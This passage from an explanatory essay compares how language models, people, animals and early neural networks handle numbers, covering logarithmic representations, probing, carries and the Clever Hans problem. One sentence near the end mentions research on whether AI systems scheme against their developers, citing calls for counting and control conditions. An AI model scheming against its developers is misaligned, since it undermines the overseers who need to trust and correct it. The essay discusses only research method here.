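Evidence from inside the models points to logarithmic spacing too. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a compressed number line in the models' activity. Cacioli studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. He found that a logarithmic scale fitted the distances between representations of numbers better than a linear one in all 16 of the later layers he examined. The same was true for durations and lengths.

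However, the spacing didn't reliably affect what the models did. When comparing numbers such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama had a Weber fraction of 0.20, which is within the human range, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its choices depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and lengths, perhaps because the problems mixed units such as minutes and hours.

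Cacioli also pushed each model's activity along the direction that encoded size. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the model's choices about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, pushing along the size direction had little more effect than a random push. The model may still use those later representations in a way that a push along one direction doesn't reveal.

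Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In seven models with seven or eight billion parameters, probes identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

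### Agreement without human text

When a language model judges numbers as people do, it may have picked up the pattern from their writing. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77, so 10 appears about six times as often as 100. A system with limited precision does well to use more of it on common numbers, which would give it a scale close to logarithmic. This explanation doesn't require a human brain, but it relies on text that people wrote, and people with a different sense of number might have written about different numbers.

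Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, avoided this problem by training a 300-million-parameter model only on sequences from randomly generated programs, with no words or numerals from human text. They gave it thousands of examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, and tested it on new numbers. The model picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when their ratio was 14 to 15. Its accuracy at judging whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third fell in the same way, from 93% to 62%.

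This is better evidence that the task itself produces the pattern, but it doesn't show that the model represents sizes as people do. The numbers were still decimal numerals, which a model could compare by reading digits from the left. For example, 400 and 800 differ in their first digit, while 700 and 750 differ only in their second. A model that used first digits well and later digits poorly would also do worse as the ratio approached 1.

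The same model showed something like a carry effect as it counted upwards from 2. For steps that needed no carry, it had learned to give the next number exactly by the time it reached three-digit numbers. It didn't learn steps with one carry, such as 4,129 to 4,130, until the four-digit numbers, or steps in which the carry passed through two or more nines until the five-digit numbers. This model can't have copied the effect from people, but the rarity of carries could explain it. By 999, the model has seen about 900 steps without a carry. It has to reach 9,999 to see 900 steps with one carry, and 99,999 to see about 1,000 with a longer one.

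Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined a less human-like kind of agreement, the patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that also make up GPT-J's circles. They found these periods in every system they tried, and even in a plain list of how often each number appears in text. They then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from each system. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the scores were:

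| System | Has periods of 2, 5 and 10 | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | yes | 78 |
| word2vec, an older method for representing words | yes | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | yes | about 0 |
| List of number frequencies | yes | about 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger pattern with period 10 than the transformer, but too much other variation kept the probe from recovering the last digit. Systems can therefore share a pattern without sharing the information that would make it useful for addition.

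Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers took up several three-digit tokens, every network learned representations from which probes could read the last digit. For each output token, the network had to find a remainder after division by 1,000, and circular representations suit that problem. When every number fitted into one token, the representations varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and probes couldn't read the last digit. Networks that added in base 15 developed representations with periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

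The task shapes what a network learns, but the task includes how the numbers are written and divided into tokens. Children who learn to add from a written page use the same number base as a language model, but they don't see numbers divided into the same tokens.

### Size is not the same as a sum

Agreement about size is weak evidence about exact sums, because even people can estimate quantities without being able to calculate exactly. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025) describes a theory that people have one system for approximate quantities, which develops before language, and another for exact calculation, which develops with culture. Howard and colleagues mention that speakers of Mundurukú, a Brazilian language with no words for large numbers, could add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above 4 or 5. Some animals can label small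 totals exactly, including a chimpanzee that used Arabic numerals, but none of the animals described here added in columns or carried.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. The human approximate number sense would be too imprecise to supply that estimate, which has to fall within 5 of the true total, 95. With a human Weber fraction of 0.10 to 0.25, the estimate would be close enough only 17% to 40% of the time, assuming its errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the Weber fraction times the total (between 9.5 and 24 here).

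The comparison could still be right about the form of the estimate if Claude's number sense is much sharper than ours. To test this, researchers could suppress the features for the last digit and see how widely the answers scatter. If the estimate follows Weber's law, the scatter should be about ten times wider for totals near 950 than for totals near 95. Claude would then need another method for larger sums, since an estimate within 5 of 950 must be accurate to about half a percent.

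Early networks that learned exact sums also behaved unlike children. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the 17 one-digit sums that include a 1, and then the 17 that include a 2. As it learned the sums with a 2, it lost the sums with a 1. Training even disrupted 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets. Learning 2 + 5 doesn't make children forget 1 + 5. The network forgot because it learned the sets one after the other, so a language model whose training text mixes all kinds of sums may largely avoid this problem.

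Strock and colleagues (2025) adjusted how easily the artificial neurons in their networks became active until each network performed like a particular child. Some of the children had a learning disability in mathematics. Networks with overactive neurons learned more slowly and made more errors, like the children with the disability. This could help explain the disability, but the networks didn't come to resemble the children independently, because the researchers adjusted them to match.

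### Clever Hans and the signing apes

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof by responding to cues that his trainer gave without realizing it, and observers mistook this for arithmetic. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s repeated this mistake. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his chimpanzee Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs they hoped to see.

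A probe can compute a carry that the network never computed, much as Hans's trainer unknowingly gave the horse the answers. Tests on untrained networks help to detect this, just as Terrace's recordings showed that teachers were prompting the chimpanzee Nim.

Research on ape language also relied too much on anecdotes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence of language, but nobody had counted how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Summerfield and colleagues recommend counting and control conditions for research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and the same advice applies to research on arithmetic. The graph of 36 + 59 is better evidence than an anecdote because Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing Claude's internal activity, but it is still a single case.

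Summerfield and colleagues also recommend parsimony, the principle that researchers should not credit a system with a complex mental process if a simpler explanation is available. The best-known version in psychology is Morgan's canon, named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan. It leads to the right conclusion about Hans, because reading a trainer's movements is simpler than doing arithmetic. It helps much less in choosing between a carry and a rotation on a circle, because neither is obviously the simpler mental process. Treating the unfamiliar method as the lesser one would be anthropocentric bias.

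Counting neurons doesn't settle which explanation is simpler. MaBouDi and colleagues needed nine simulated neurons to solve their task without using number. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, needed only four to estimate how many items a bee had seen, because the bee's habit of flying past the items one by one made the task much simpler. MaBouDi and colleagues showed that their bees weren't relying on number by using a pair of cards on which the number and the visual cues led to opposite choices.
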